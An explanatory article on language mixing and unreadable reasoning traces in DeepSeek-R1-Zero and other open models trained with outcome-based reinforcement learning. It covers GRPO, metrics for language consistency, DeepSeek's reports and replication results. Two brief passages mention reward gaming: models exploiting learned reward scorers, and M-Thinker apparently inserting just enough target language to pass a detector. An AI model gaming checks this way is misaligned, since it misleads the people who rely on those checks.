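# Language mixing and unreadable reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and open models trained on final answers

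## Training on final answers, and what makes a reasoning trace unreadable

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It learned to solve problems in mathematics, programming and science through reinforcement learning. The model wrote many attempts at each problem, and a fixed rule scored each attempt on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a simple layout. Training then made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The reasoning that the model wrote before each answer could take any form, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese or became hard to read.

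A model's written working is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. People read traces to follow how a model reached an answer. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) argue in *AdaMame* that a trace in an unfamiliar language can make it harder for a user to understand and trust the response. Since DeepSeek-R1-Zero, other groups have also trained open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on final answers. Some of those runs produced garbled or mixed-language traces, and others did not.

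### From base model to zero RL

Developers first train a language model only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is called a base model. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions or to recognize where a response should end, so it may answer a question and then continue into unrelated text.

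Developers usually deal with this in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses that people have written or selected. The second is reinforcement learning, often with a reward from another model trained to predict human preferences. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) note in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that the examples are mostly in one language, to make them readable for people, and that preference rewards reinforce the same kind of text. Both stages therefore push a model towards orderly prose in one language.

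*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines zero RL as reinforcement learning that starts directly from the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand, and applies it to ten open base models. DeepSeek chose this route because it hypothesized that human-written solutions, which often leave out explicit checking and second thoughts, would narrow the strategies the model could find. R1-Zero's only guidance on form was a short English template with instructions to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, but no instruction about which language to use.

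Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer and does not score the steps leading to it. Developers can use it with or without supervised fine-tuning first. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying it to a base model that had not been fine-tuned on curated responses, but used supervised fine-tuning first for R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1.

### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zeng and colleagues also used. For each question $q$, the model samples a group of $G$ responses, $o_1, \dots, o_G$ (16 for R1-Zero). A program then gives each response a reward $r_i$. For math questions, it compares the boxed final answer with the known answer, and for programming questions, it runs the code on test cases. DeepSeek added a format reward, with equal weight, for enclosing the reasoning in the required tags.

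Next, the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage by comparing the response with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that 4 of 16 responses are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one response is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so training reinforces a correct response more strongly when it is rarer. If all 16 earn the same reward, none is above the mean and the group gives no basis for preferring one to another. The format reward often has no effect on the advantages, because once every response uses the tags, it adds the same amount to every reward and to the mean.

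The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over many questions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability it assigned when it sampled that response. Training pushes the probability up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative. Once the ratio $\rho_i$ passes a limit set by $\varepsilon$, the clip function stops further change in that direction from improving the objective, so that one batch of responses does not move the model too far.

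The remaining term, the Kullback–Leibler or KL term, is a penalty for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1$$

The KL term is zero when both models give the response the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. For a response that training has made twice as likely, the term is about 0.19, or about 0.0002 after multiplying by R1-Zero's coefficient $\beta$ of 0.001. The advantages in the example above are thousands of times larger.

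Only the KL penalty depends on wording, and only indirectly, because it favours text the reference model would probably have written, whatever its language or readability. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained, so the penalty kept R1-Zero close to a recent version of itself rather than to the original base model.

No part of the reward measures how readable the trace is. An all-English solution and one that switches to Chinese halfway through earn the same reward if both give the right answer in the right tags, and within one group they have the same advantage. The advantage applies to the whole response, so the update reinforces everything in a correct response, including stray words. The objective therefore allows the model to switch languages, but does not by itself explain why it would.

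### Four faults under one name

Reports call reasoning traces unreadable for several largely unrelated reasons. The best known is language mixing, which means using more than one natural language in a single trace. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an English question about how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model works out in English that the least common multiple is 60, switches to Chinese to look for multiples of 60, and concludes in English. A bilingual reader can follow every step. Mixing can also be much slighter. Li and colleagues quote a Chinese sentence in which the only English word is "undefined".

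In a wholesale switch, the model writes almost the entire trace in one language other than the prompt's. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) studied ordinary responses and distinguished answering an Arabic prompt entirely in English from using English only for some lines or scattered words. A wholesale switch can produce flawless English, which is unreadable only to someone who does not know English. Many papers blur this distinction. Wang and colleagues define language mixing as reasoning steps that contain tokens from languages other than the prompt's, which includes an all-English trace after a Hindi question, even though that trace uses only one language.

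Grammar or meaning can also break down, in one language or in several. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected 7,000 traces from 15 models and used a language model to rate the code-switched ones, which alternate between languages, separately for fluency and for accuracy in the choice of terms. The two ratings could differ, as in traces after Burmese prompts, which read naturally but often used the wrong words. The fluency ratings had a correlation of only 0.45 with reference scores on a dataset that people had evaluated, so the distinction between fluency and accuracy is better supported than the ratings themselves.

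Repetition is a separate failure in which the model writes the same passage over and over, often until it reaches a length limit. The repeated text can be in good English, but the faults also occur together. Zeng and colleagues found "incoherent, mixed-language gibberish" in the output of Mistral-7B, one of the models they trained, and many of its responses had hit the length limit.

### Measuring language

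DeepSeek's own measure is a share of words. In training DeepSeek-R1 it added a reward for language consistency, which it defined as

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words in the trace}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

This score reflects small amounts of mixing, but not where the foreign words fall. A trace that changes language once at the midpoint and one that alternates with every word can both score 0.5. A trace written entirely in the target language scores 1 even if it is fluent nonsense.

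Many multilingual studies instead run a language detector, a program that estimates which language a text is in, over the whole trace and record whether its top estimate matches the prompt. A trace can then contain a good deal of foreign text and still score a perfect 1.0, as in an example from Ki and colleagues. *Think Natively* (2025) introduced M-Thinker, a small model rewarded in training for passing such a detector, and reports 91.83% consistency for its first version across ten languages. Ki and colleagues tested the same version with a stricter check on every line and word, and it scored 12.8%. The two tests used different benchmarks and partly different languages, which may explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain most of it. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reproduces a passage of M-Thinker's Thai reasoning that contains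 English and Chinese fragments, and concludes that the model had learned to insert just enough of the target language to pass.

The stricter check comes from Marchisio and colleagues. Their line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. Their word-level pass rate (WPR) is the share of the remaining responses that contain no stray foreign word. The two combine in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

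$$\mathrm{LCPR} = 2 \times \frac{\mathrm{LPR} \times \mathrm{WPR}}{\mathrm{LPR} + \mathrm{WPR}}$$

If a model answers one Arabic prompt in a hundred in Arabic and the rest in English, it has an LPR of 1%, a WPR of 100% and a combined score of 2%. The method also misses some language mixing. Detectors are unreliable on short text, so Marchisio and colleagues apply theirs only to lines of more than four words. To find single words, they search non-Latin text for English vocabulary and Latin-script text for characters from other scripts, so they miss a Spanish word in an English trace.

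Other studies use a threshold to classify a trace's language. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) labels a trace as the benchmark's language or English if at least 80% of its letters belong to that language, and as mixed otherwise. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a 90% threshold and scores traces and final answers separately, since a model can reason in one language and answer in another. *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (2025) runs a language detector on each successive 32-token window to track changes within a trace. This locates sustained changes of language, but it can miss a word or two of Chinese in a mostly English window.

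Li and colleagues remove formulas, which belong to no particular language, and then count how often the text switches between English and Chinese. They also record how many tokens separate the switches and what fraction of tokens is in a language other than the prompt's. A switch count detects alternation that a word share would hide, but it tends to rise with the length of the trace, and it is zero for a trace entirely in the wrong language. Lin and Jurgens correct for length with the I-Index, the share of adjacent token pairs in which the language changes.

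Entropy expresses how evenly text divides among languages. If language $k$ has share $p_k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is zero when one language accounts for everything. Wang and colleagues detect the language of each line, average the shares over a whole dataset, and take the entropy of the result. By that calculation, a model that reasons only in English after Hindi prompts scores zero, exactly like a model that never leaves Hindi. A model that writes half its traces wholly in Hindi and half wholly in English scores 0.69 (with natural logarithms), although no trace mixes anything. Lines on which the detector has low confidence go down as "unknown", and these, Wang and colleagues remark, are usually lines that mix languages or consist mostly of symbols. The formula works equally well with scripts in place of languages. Scripts are easier to identify reliably, but English and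 French then look the same.

Pass rates also depend on whether English counts as foreign. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four models on ordinary responses, not reasoning traces, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. When English was treated as neutral, 99.92% of words and 96.68% of responses passed, but only 63.27% of responses passed when English was treated as an error. Choo and colleagues use "word pass rate" for a share of words, while Marchisio and colleagues use "word-level pass rate" for a share of responses.

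### Measuring repetition

A response that repeats the same text in correct English passes all of these language tests. Developers look for such loops with the clip ratio, the share of responses that reach the length limit before they finish. (This is unrelated to the clip function in GRPO.) Zeng and colleagues track the ratio because base models often fail to stop early in training, and because a model may repeat itself endlessly after training has collapsed. They also report the average length of the responses that ended normally, since loops alone can inflate the average over all responses.

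You can't tell from a high clip ratio why traces reached the length limit. Sound reasoning can also be long enough to reach it, and this seems to have happened in R1-Zero's training, because accuracy and response length both jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in the run. A trace that repeats itself for a page and then stops does not raise the ratio. Some language studies, including the one by Wang and colleagues, avoid the problem by discarding unfinished traces, but their figures then exclude any language mixing in those traces.

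### One trace, several verdicts

A 200-word trace written in response to an English prompt could have 186 English words and 14 Chinese ones. The Chinese words might form one unbroken passage in the middle or be scattered singly among the English ones.

| Measure | One Chinese passage | 14 scattered words |
|---|---|---|
| Share of English words | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Detector's top language | English | English |
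| Threshold of 80% of letters | English | English |
| Test for any foreign word | mixed | mixed |
| Number of switches | 2 | 28 |
| I-Index, counted in words | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Entropy over words (natural logarithm) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A developer with a thousand such traces could correctly report a consistency of 93%, a consistency of 100%, or a mixing rate of 100%, depending on the measure. Figures for real output also vary with the measure. Li and colleagues gave Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems to QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. It switched languages on 77.4% of the problems, but only 4.28% of its tokens were in a language other than Chinese. Published rates of language mixing are therefore directly comparable only if the studies count the same unit, apply the same threshold, and treat English and formulas the same way.

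## What DeepSeek reported about R1-Zero

DeepSeek published no rate of language mixing for R1-Zero on any of these measures, but it described the training run in detail, commented briefly on the traces, and explained how it cleaned some of them up to train R1. Its first account, *DeepSeek-R1*, came out in January 2025. A revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September, with a long supplement that contains most of the detail about data.

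### The training run

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, including a large amount of mathematics and code. It did not deliberately add model-written text, but it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The training text therefore included a great deal of worked reasoning, which DeepSeek believes is why the base model could produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

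The supplement lists 26,000 training questions in mathematics, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, plus 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 bugs to fix. All were in Chinese or English, but DeepSeek does not say how many were in each language. Unless DeepSeek had a second prompt template for the Chinese questions, they reached the model inside English instructions.

At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, 512 in all. DeepSeek sampled them at a temperature of 1, drawing each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The run lasted 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million responses. Guo and colleagues report that the run made 1.6 passes through the data. That would require about 208,000 questions, more than twice as many as the supplement lists. DeepSeek does not explain the gap, but the list may not match exactly what R1-Zero trained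 on.

DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, so only the last 2,200 steps allowed the longer responses.

DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards. It decided against scoring the reasoning with a second neural network because it had found that a model in large-scale training learns to exploit such a scorer's weaknesses. That decision also ruled out the kind of reward that might have favoured clear prose. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* describes the same trade-off: reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and code, where a program can verify the answer, but less well for what people like to read, which is subjective.

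### Accuracy

DeepSeek tracked progress mainly on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from a set of responses. Human competitors averaged 37.8%. The model improved most on hard questions. On the MATH benchmark, it soon reached 90% or more on the three easiest levels, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to about 90% during training.

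R1-Zero outscored the finished R1 on some tests. It got 88.1% on problems from China's national high-school olympiad, compared with R1's 78.8%, and 75.8% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 71.5%. Whatever their faults, its traces usually led to correct answers on problems like these. But the scores average over all traces, so you can't tell whether those that mixed languages did better or worse than the rest.

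R1-Zero did far worse than R1 on tests of general helpfulness. In AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges which of two responses is better, R1-Zero won 24.7% of comparisons and R1 won 87.6%. DeepSeek showed the judge only the summary that follows the reasoning, and R1-Zero's summaries contained only the final answer. Its low score is probably due more to those bare answers than to anything in the reasoning traces, including their poor readability.

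### DeepSeek's remarks on the traces

Guo and colleagues list "poor readability and language mixing" among R1-Zero's problems and describe the model as "occasionally combining English and Chinese" in a single response. In January, DeepSeek had named the same two problems without the word "occasionally". It also wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1-Zero's content was "often not suitable for reading", since responses might mix languages or lack markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type, to highlight the answer.

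"Often" and "occasionally" do not conflict, because "often" refers to everything that made a response unpleasant to read, including plain layout, while "occasionally" refers only to the mixing of English and Chinese. Quoting "often" as the frequency of language mixing in R1-Zero misreads the sentence. Neither word is a count. In a run of 5.3 million responses, a mixing rate of 1% would have produced about 53,000 mixed traces, so DeepSeek's staff could have seen the problem regularly even if it was rare.

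The *DeepSeek-R1* model card, DeepSeek's description of the model for people who download it, also lists "endless repetition" among R1-Zero's faults. Neither paper lists repetition as a problem with R1-Zero, although DeepSeek screened for it when reusing the traces.

DeepSeek gave no examples of these faults. The only R1-Zero trace in the main text of either paper is the "aha moment", a shortened excerpt from an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of an equation with nested square roots. After some algebra, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the beginning. The excerpt is entirely in English and easy to follow. DeepSeek chose it to show the model rechecking its work, so it is poor evidence of what a typical trace looked like. The supplement includes complete traces for a mathematics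 problem, a programming task and a poem, all in English, but these come from R1's fine-tuning data. None of the supplement's numbered listings is a raw R1-Zero trace.

### The base model as an explanation

In January, DeepSeek gave no reason for the mixing. Guo and colleagues attribute R1-Zero's problems to its base model, which learned from several languages, "especially English and Chinese". In the supplement, they write more cautiously that the mostly Chinese and English training text "might be the cause" of the mixing when there is no reward for language consistency.

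This idea is plausible, since a model that had never learned Chinese would be unlikely to switch into it. But DeepSeek reports no comparison that would test it, such as the same training applied to a base model with only one main language. DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a second base model, Alibaba's Qwen-32B, for more than 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* gives that model's scores, including 47.0% on AIME, but doesn't describe the language of its traces.

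The explanation is also incomplete. Bilingual training text explains how the model could use both languages, but not why it switched in the middle of a solution instead of staying in the language of the question. It also doesn't explain the traces that were hard to read for other reasons.

### The January and September versions

| | January 2025 | *Nature*, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's AIME accuracy | 71.0% | 77.9% |
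| Frequency of mixing | not stated | "occasionally" |
| Cause of mixing | not stated | languages of the base model's training text |
| Language of the questions | not stated | Chinese or English |
| Number of steps and length limit | "thousands" of steps, no limit given | 10,400 steps, 32,768 tokens and then 65,536 |
| Clean-up of traces for R1 | brief outline | filters, translation, rewriting and human checks |

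R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose between the versions, as did its score on graduate-level science, from 73.3% to 75.8%. Its results on MATH-500 and the two programming benchmarks stayed the same. DeepSeek doesn't explain the changes. The January figures may come from an earlier point in the run, before the jump that followed the longer length limit. If so, DeepSeek's two descriptions of the traces may also refer to different stages of training.

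Peer review led to some of the additions. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek responded to reviewers by toning down its anthropomorphic descriptions and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of data it had trained on. DeepSeek may have added its remarks about the languages in the base model's training text for the same reason.

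### Filtering and rewriting the traces

DeepSeek trained R1 partly on output from R1-Zero, and how it filtered that output is indirect evidence of what was wrong with it. Like R1-Zero, R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, but DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, which it called cold-start data. To make these, it collected thousands of varied questions and had R1-Zero answer each one several times. It kept only responses with a correct final answer and a readable format, and its format rules included checks for repetition and mixed language.

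DeepSeek-V3, the company's instruction-following model, then revised the remaining responses. To deal with language mixing, DeepSeek instructed it to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short solution in that language, because R1-Zero had given only the final answer.

Human annotators rewrote some traces in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek gave these to a language model as examples for rewriting other traces, and annotators checked all of its output. Much of this rewriting changed the tone and had little to do with legibility. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, but DeepSeek wanted "I" because it thought users would find such reasoning more intuitive and engaging. DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that this style may lead users to trust it more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning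 mainly reflects its own engineering. R1's readable traces are therefore a poor guide to what R1-Zero wrote.

DeepSeek translated traces that had already passed a filter for mixed language. Either the filter let some mixed traces through, or the translation was meant for traces written entirely in the wrong language, which a test for mixing could miss. DeepSeek does not describe the filter in enough detail to tell which. It had also discarded wrong responses before translating, so the language problem seems to have affected correct responses as well.

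However, the clean-up is little help in judging how common these faults were. DeepSeek doesn't report how many traces each filter removed, and because it sampled several responses per question, it could have discarded most of them and still covered most questions. If it had eight correct responses to each question and only 30% of them were readable, about 94% of the questions would still have yielded at least one usable trace. A careful developer might also filter out a fault that appeared in only one trace in a hundred.

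DeepSeek warns in the supplement that, without proper control, model responses may mix languages "regardless of the language used in the query". This is the closest it comes to linking the problem to the language of the question. The warning suggests that both English and Chinese questions could lead to mixed-language responses, but it is about model responses in general and includes no figures.

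Guo and colleagues also report how the base model performed after fine-tuning on the cleaned examples. This intermediate model followed formatting instructions much better than R1-Zero, scoring 71.7% instead of 46.6% on the IFEval benchmark, but its AIME accuracy was lower, at 59.0%. DeepSeek had trained it from the base model on a few thousand examples, without R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, so the gap in accuracy doesn't show what R1-Zero would lose by being made readable. DeepSeek attributes the lower accuracy to the small size of the cold-start dataset.

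### Remarks about R1 that do not apply to R1-Zero

The harsher remark in both versions, that the model's output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", is about a later model, the checkpoint from R1's first round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used this checkpoint to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples for another round of fine-tuning, and threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks.

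DeepSeek had trained this checkpoint on cleaned cold-start data and then with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The checkpoint still produced enough mixed-language or disorderly text to need a filter, so unreadable traces were not limited to zero RL, and the two remedies did not remove them completely. The remark about chaotic output describes this checkpoint, so it isn't evidence of how chaotic R1-Zero's own traces were.

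DeepSeek also observed that reasoning "often exhibits language mixing", particularly when the training questions were in several languages. *DeepSeek-R1* reports this about R1's first round of reinforcement learning, and the *Nature* version reports it about the second. Neither paper applies it to R1-Zero, although R1-Zero's training questions were also in two languages.

DeepSeek also uses "language mixing" for a limitation of the finished R1, which might reason and answer entirely in English when a user asks a question in another language, such as Spanish. Guo and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the base model was trained mainly on Chinese and English and so gets better results when it reasons in one of them.

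### Repetition and sampling settings

How much the model repeats itself depends partly on how its tokens are chosen. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so no randomness can break a loop once it starts. DeepSeek found that greedy decoding of models with long outputs led to "higher repetition rates" and to results that varied considerably between checkpoints. For its evaluations, it therefore sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged over many responses, 64 per question for AIME.

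DeepSeek gives no repetition rates for either method, and the remark covers long-output reasoning models in general. Very random sampling can also make text incoherent, so DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in R1's second round of reinforcement learning. A user who runs R1-Zero with greedy decoding may see many more loops than DeepSeek did, so a published rate of unreadable traces would mean little without the sampling settings.

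### Missing measurements

Of the missing information, the finished model's rate of language mixing is the easiest to obtain, because DeepSeek released R1-Zero's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can sample traces from the model and count how many mix languages.

It is much harder to recover how language mixing changed during training. The only curve of language consistency that DeepSeek published comes from a smaller model that it had fine-tuned first. DeepSeek does not mention intermediate checkpoints among the models it released, and it estimates that the GPU time to repeat the run would cost about $202,000. It did count ten words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step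 8,000. All ten words are English, so the count leaves out any second thoughts that the model expressed in Chinese, and a drift between the two languages would have changed the totals. A similar count of Chinese and English words would have shown whether mixing grew, shrank or was there from the start.

DeepSeek also gives no breakdown by the language of the question, and an overall rate would be ambiguous without one. If a fifth of the questions were in Chinese, a mixing rate of 10% could mean that one in ten traces was mixed for questions in each language, or that half the traces for Chinese questions were mixed and none of those for English ones. The first pattern would suggest that the model mixes languages regardless of the question's language, and the second that it tends to switch into English.

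DeepSeek never defines readability, but its complaints and filters suggest roughly what it meant. A response was hard to read if it mixed languages, repeated itself, ran on in long paragraphs, contained blocks of code or gave the answer without a summary. The standard also differed between answers and reasoning. DeepSeek criticized R1-Zero for answers without markdown, but designed R1's reasoning style to avoid markdown so that the text would flow. Almost all of these criteria concern language and layout, so a trace could meet them all and still skip a step that a reader needs to check the argument.

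## What happened when others trained different base models

DeepSeek attributed the language mixing to its base model's training text but published no comparison with a different base model. Other groups have since run similar training on models from several families. One of those models wrote gibberish. Others put Chinese or Russian words into reasoning that still made sense, and some reports don't mention the language of the reasoning.

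### Ten base models with nearly the same recipe

SimpleRL-Zoo, in which Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models, is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Five were general models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and a sixth was that family's mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other four were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.1, and Mistral-Small-24B.

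All the training problems were in English. They came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a collection of competition problems rated from 1 to 5 in difficulty. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with no reward for format. In each iteration, the model wrote eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response.

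The models shared most but not all settings. Zeng and colleagues made three sets of about 8,000 problems each: easy (GSM8K and level 1 of MATH), medium (levels 1 to 4) and hard (levels 3 to 5). Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B trained on the easy set, the smallest Qwen model on the medium set, and the rest on the hard set. Four of the weaker models received a simple prompt that ended "Let's think step by step", because more complex prompts had led such models to write irrelevant or nonsensical text early in training. The KL penalty was ten times larger for models above 14 billion parameters. A difference between two of these models could therefore come from the base model, the problems, the prompt or the penalty.

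Most of the ten models kept their clip ratio below 5% while their completed responses grew longer. Mistral-7B had a high clip ratio, and the average length of its completed responses fluctuated a lot. When Zeng and colleagues read its output, they found "incoherent, mixed-language gibberish". They don't say which languages were mixed, how many responses they read, or what point in training the responses came from.

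Mistral-7B nevertheless became much more accurate:

| Base model | GSM8K, before and after (%) | MATH-500, before and after (%) | Average of six benchmarks, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 5.3 → 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | 10.6 → 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 | 11.3 → 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.7 → 49.5 | 15.8 → 34.4 | 12.1 → 20.9 |
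| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | 40.3 → 55.2 |

The gains are approximate, because Zeng and colleagues used greedy decoding for the base models and random sampling for the trained ones. Even so, Mistral-7B could hardly have solved three-quarters of GSM8K if it wrote only gibberish. Probably only some of its responses were gibberish, perhaps mainly those to harder problems, most of which it got wrong.

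Qwen2.5-Math-7B also had a high clip ratio, but Zeng and colleagues attribute this largely to its context window of about 4,000 tokens, less than half that of the other models. The length of its completed responses hardly changed, and its average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 59.5%. A tight limit can cut off useful work in other runs too. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a sizable improvement in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with zero RL, partly from raising the limit from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens.

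In some cases, training on final answers made traces easier to read. In one before-and-after example, the base model's attempt breaks off into a stray chat-template marker, while the trained model works through the same problem step by step. Mistral-Small-24B almost never checked or revised its work before this training, but did so in about half its responses afterwards. The gibberish from Mistral-7B therefore wasn't common to all of Mistral's models.

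### Problems that were too hard

Zeng and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on all three sets of problems. Mistral-7B did worse as the problems got harder. On the hard set, it rarely earned a reward, and its responses became much longer without becoming more accurate. Zeng and colleagues call this a training collapse. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, had its lowest accuracy and shortest responses after training on the easy set.

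GRPO's arithmetic helps explain why Mistral-7B learned so little, since a group of eight wrong responses gives it nothing to reinforce. Before training, Mistral-7B solved 4.2% of MATH-500. If it had the same chance on every problem, all eight attempts would fail on about 71% of them:

$$(1 - 0.042)^8 \approx 0.71$$

At its GSM8K accuracy of 21.2%, the share of failed groups would be about 15%. For Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 64.6% of MATH-500, it would be about 0.02%. The real share on the hard set was probably higher for both models, because that set leaves out the easiest problems and a model's chance of success varies from problem to problem.

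This explains the lack of progress but not the longer responses. It also doesn't explain the gibberish, because Mistral-7B's main run used the easy set. Zeng and colleagues don't compare the language of the model's traces across the three sets, so there is no evidence on whether harder problems made the mixing worse.

When Zeng and colleagues applied a penalty of −1 to answers outside the required box, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer responses without becoming more accurate, and collapsed. Mistral-Small-24B became unstable when it sampled only one or four responses per problem. Versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B trained at a high sampling temperature often repeated themselves under greedy decoding, which is consistent with DeepSeek's experience with its long-output models.

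### The prompt and the Llama models

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) describes a training method that rewards agreement among a model's own answers, so it doesn't need known solutions. Qwen2.5 base models gave fairly consistent answers from the start and improved with training. Llama 3 base models gave very inconsistent answers, and their training never converged. The researchers concluded that Llama needed supervised fine-tuning first.

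Zeng and colleagues avoided that step by using known answers, easy problems and a bare prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy doubled. So the earlier failure doesn't show that Llama base models are unsuited to zero RL. When a model's answers are scattered, rewarding agreement gives little guidance, but rewarding correct answers can still reinforce the few that are right.

The prompt can also make a base model look more or less capable than it is. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and DeepSeek base models on 500 MATH questions before any reinforcement learning. The Llama-3.1 and DeepSeek models needed a suitable template to answer a question instead of continuing its text, but Qwen2.5 did about 60% better with no template. The researchers suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining text included questions joined to their answers. An unsuitable template could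 destroy a model's reasoning ability, which reinforcement learning then had to rebuild. Disorderly text early in a run may therefore come from a poor match between the model and its prompt.

### Chinese words in solutions to English puzzles

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey claims that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver claims that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The model has to work out whether each of them is a knight or a knave. A program generated fewer than 5,000 of these puzzles, all in English, with three to seven characters each. Over 3,600 training steps, the model's average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%.

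Xie and colleagues tracked how often certain words appeared during the first 1,800 steps. Chinese words began to appear in the English responses and gradually became more common. The researchers call the model's use of Chinese in its reasoning "frequent" and note that the training data was entirely in English.

This is better evidence than a general remark because it comes from a count made during training. But Xie and colleagues counted words, not traces, so the curve doesn't show what share of traces mixed languages. They also found that responses containing certain foreign words tended to earn lower rewards.

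The run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which had already learned to follow instructions, so it wasn't strictly zero RL. Xie and colleagues also tried the base version, Qwen2.5-7B. The two had nearly the same reward and accuracy curves, although the base model's responses lengthened faster. The researchers didn't compare the languages the models used, so it's unclear whether the base model used more Chinese.

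Li and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions mixed languages less than base models did, and that models trained on verifiable answers mixed them most. Instruction training may therefore usually suppress mixing, but in the Logic-RL run it didn't prevent Chinese from appearing once the model was rewarded only for its answers and their format.

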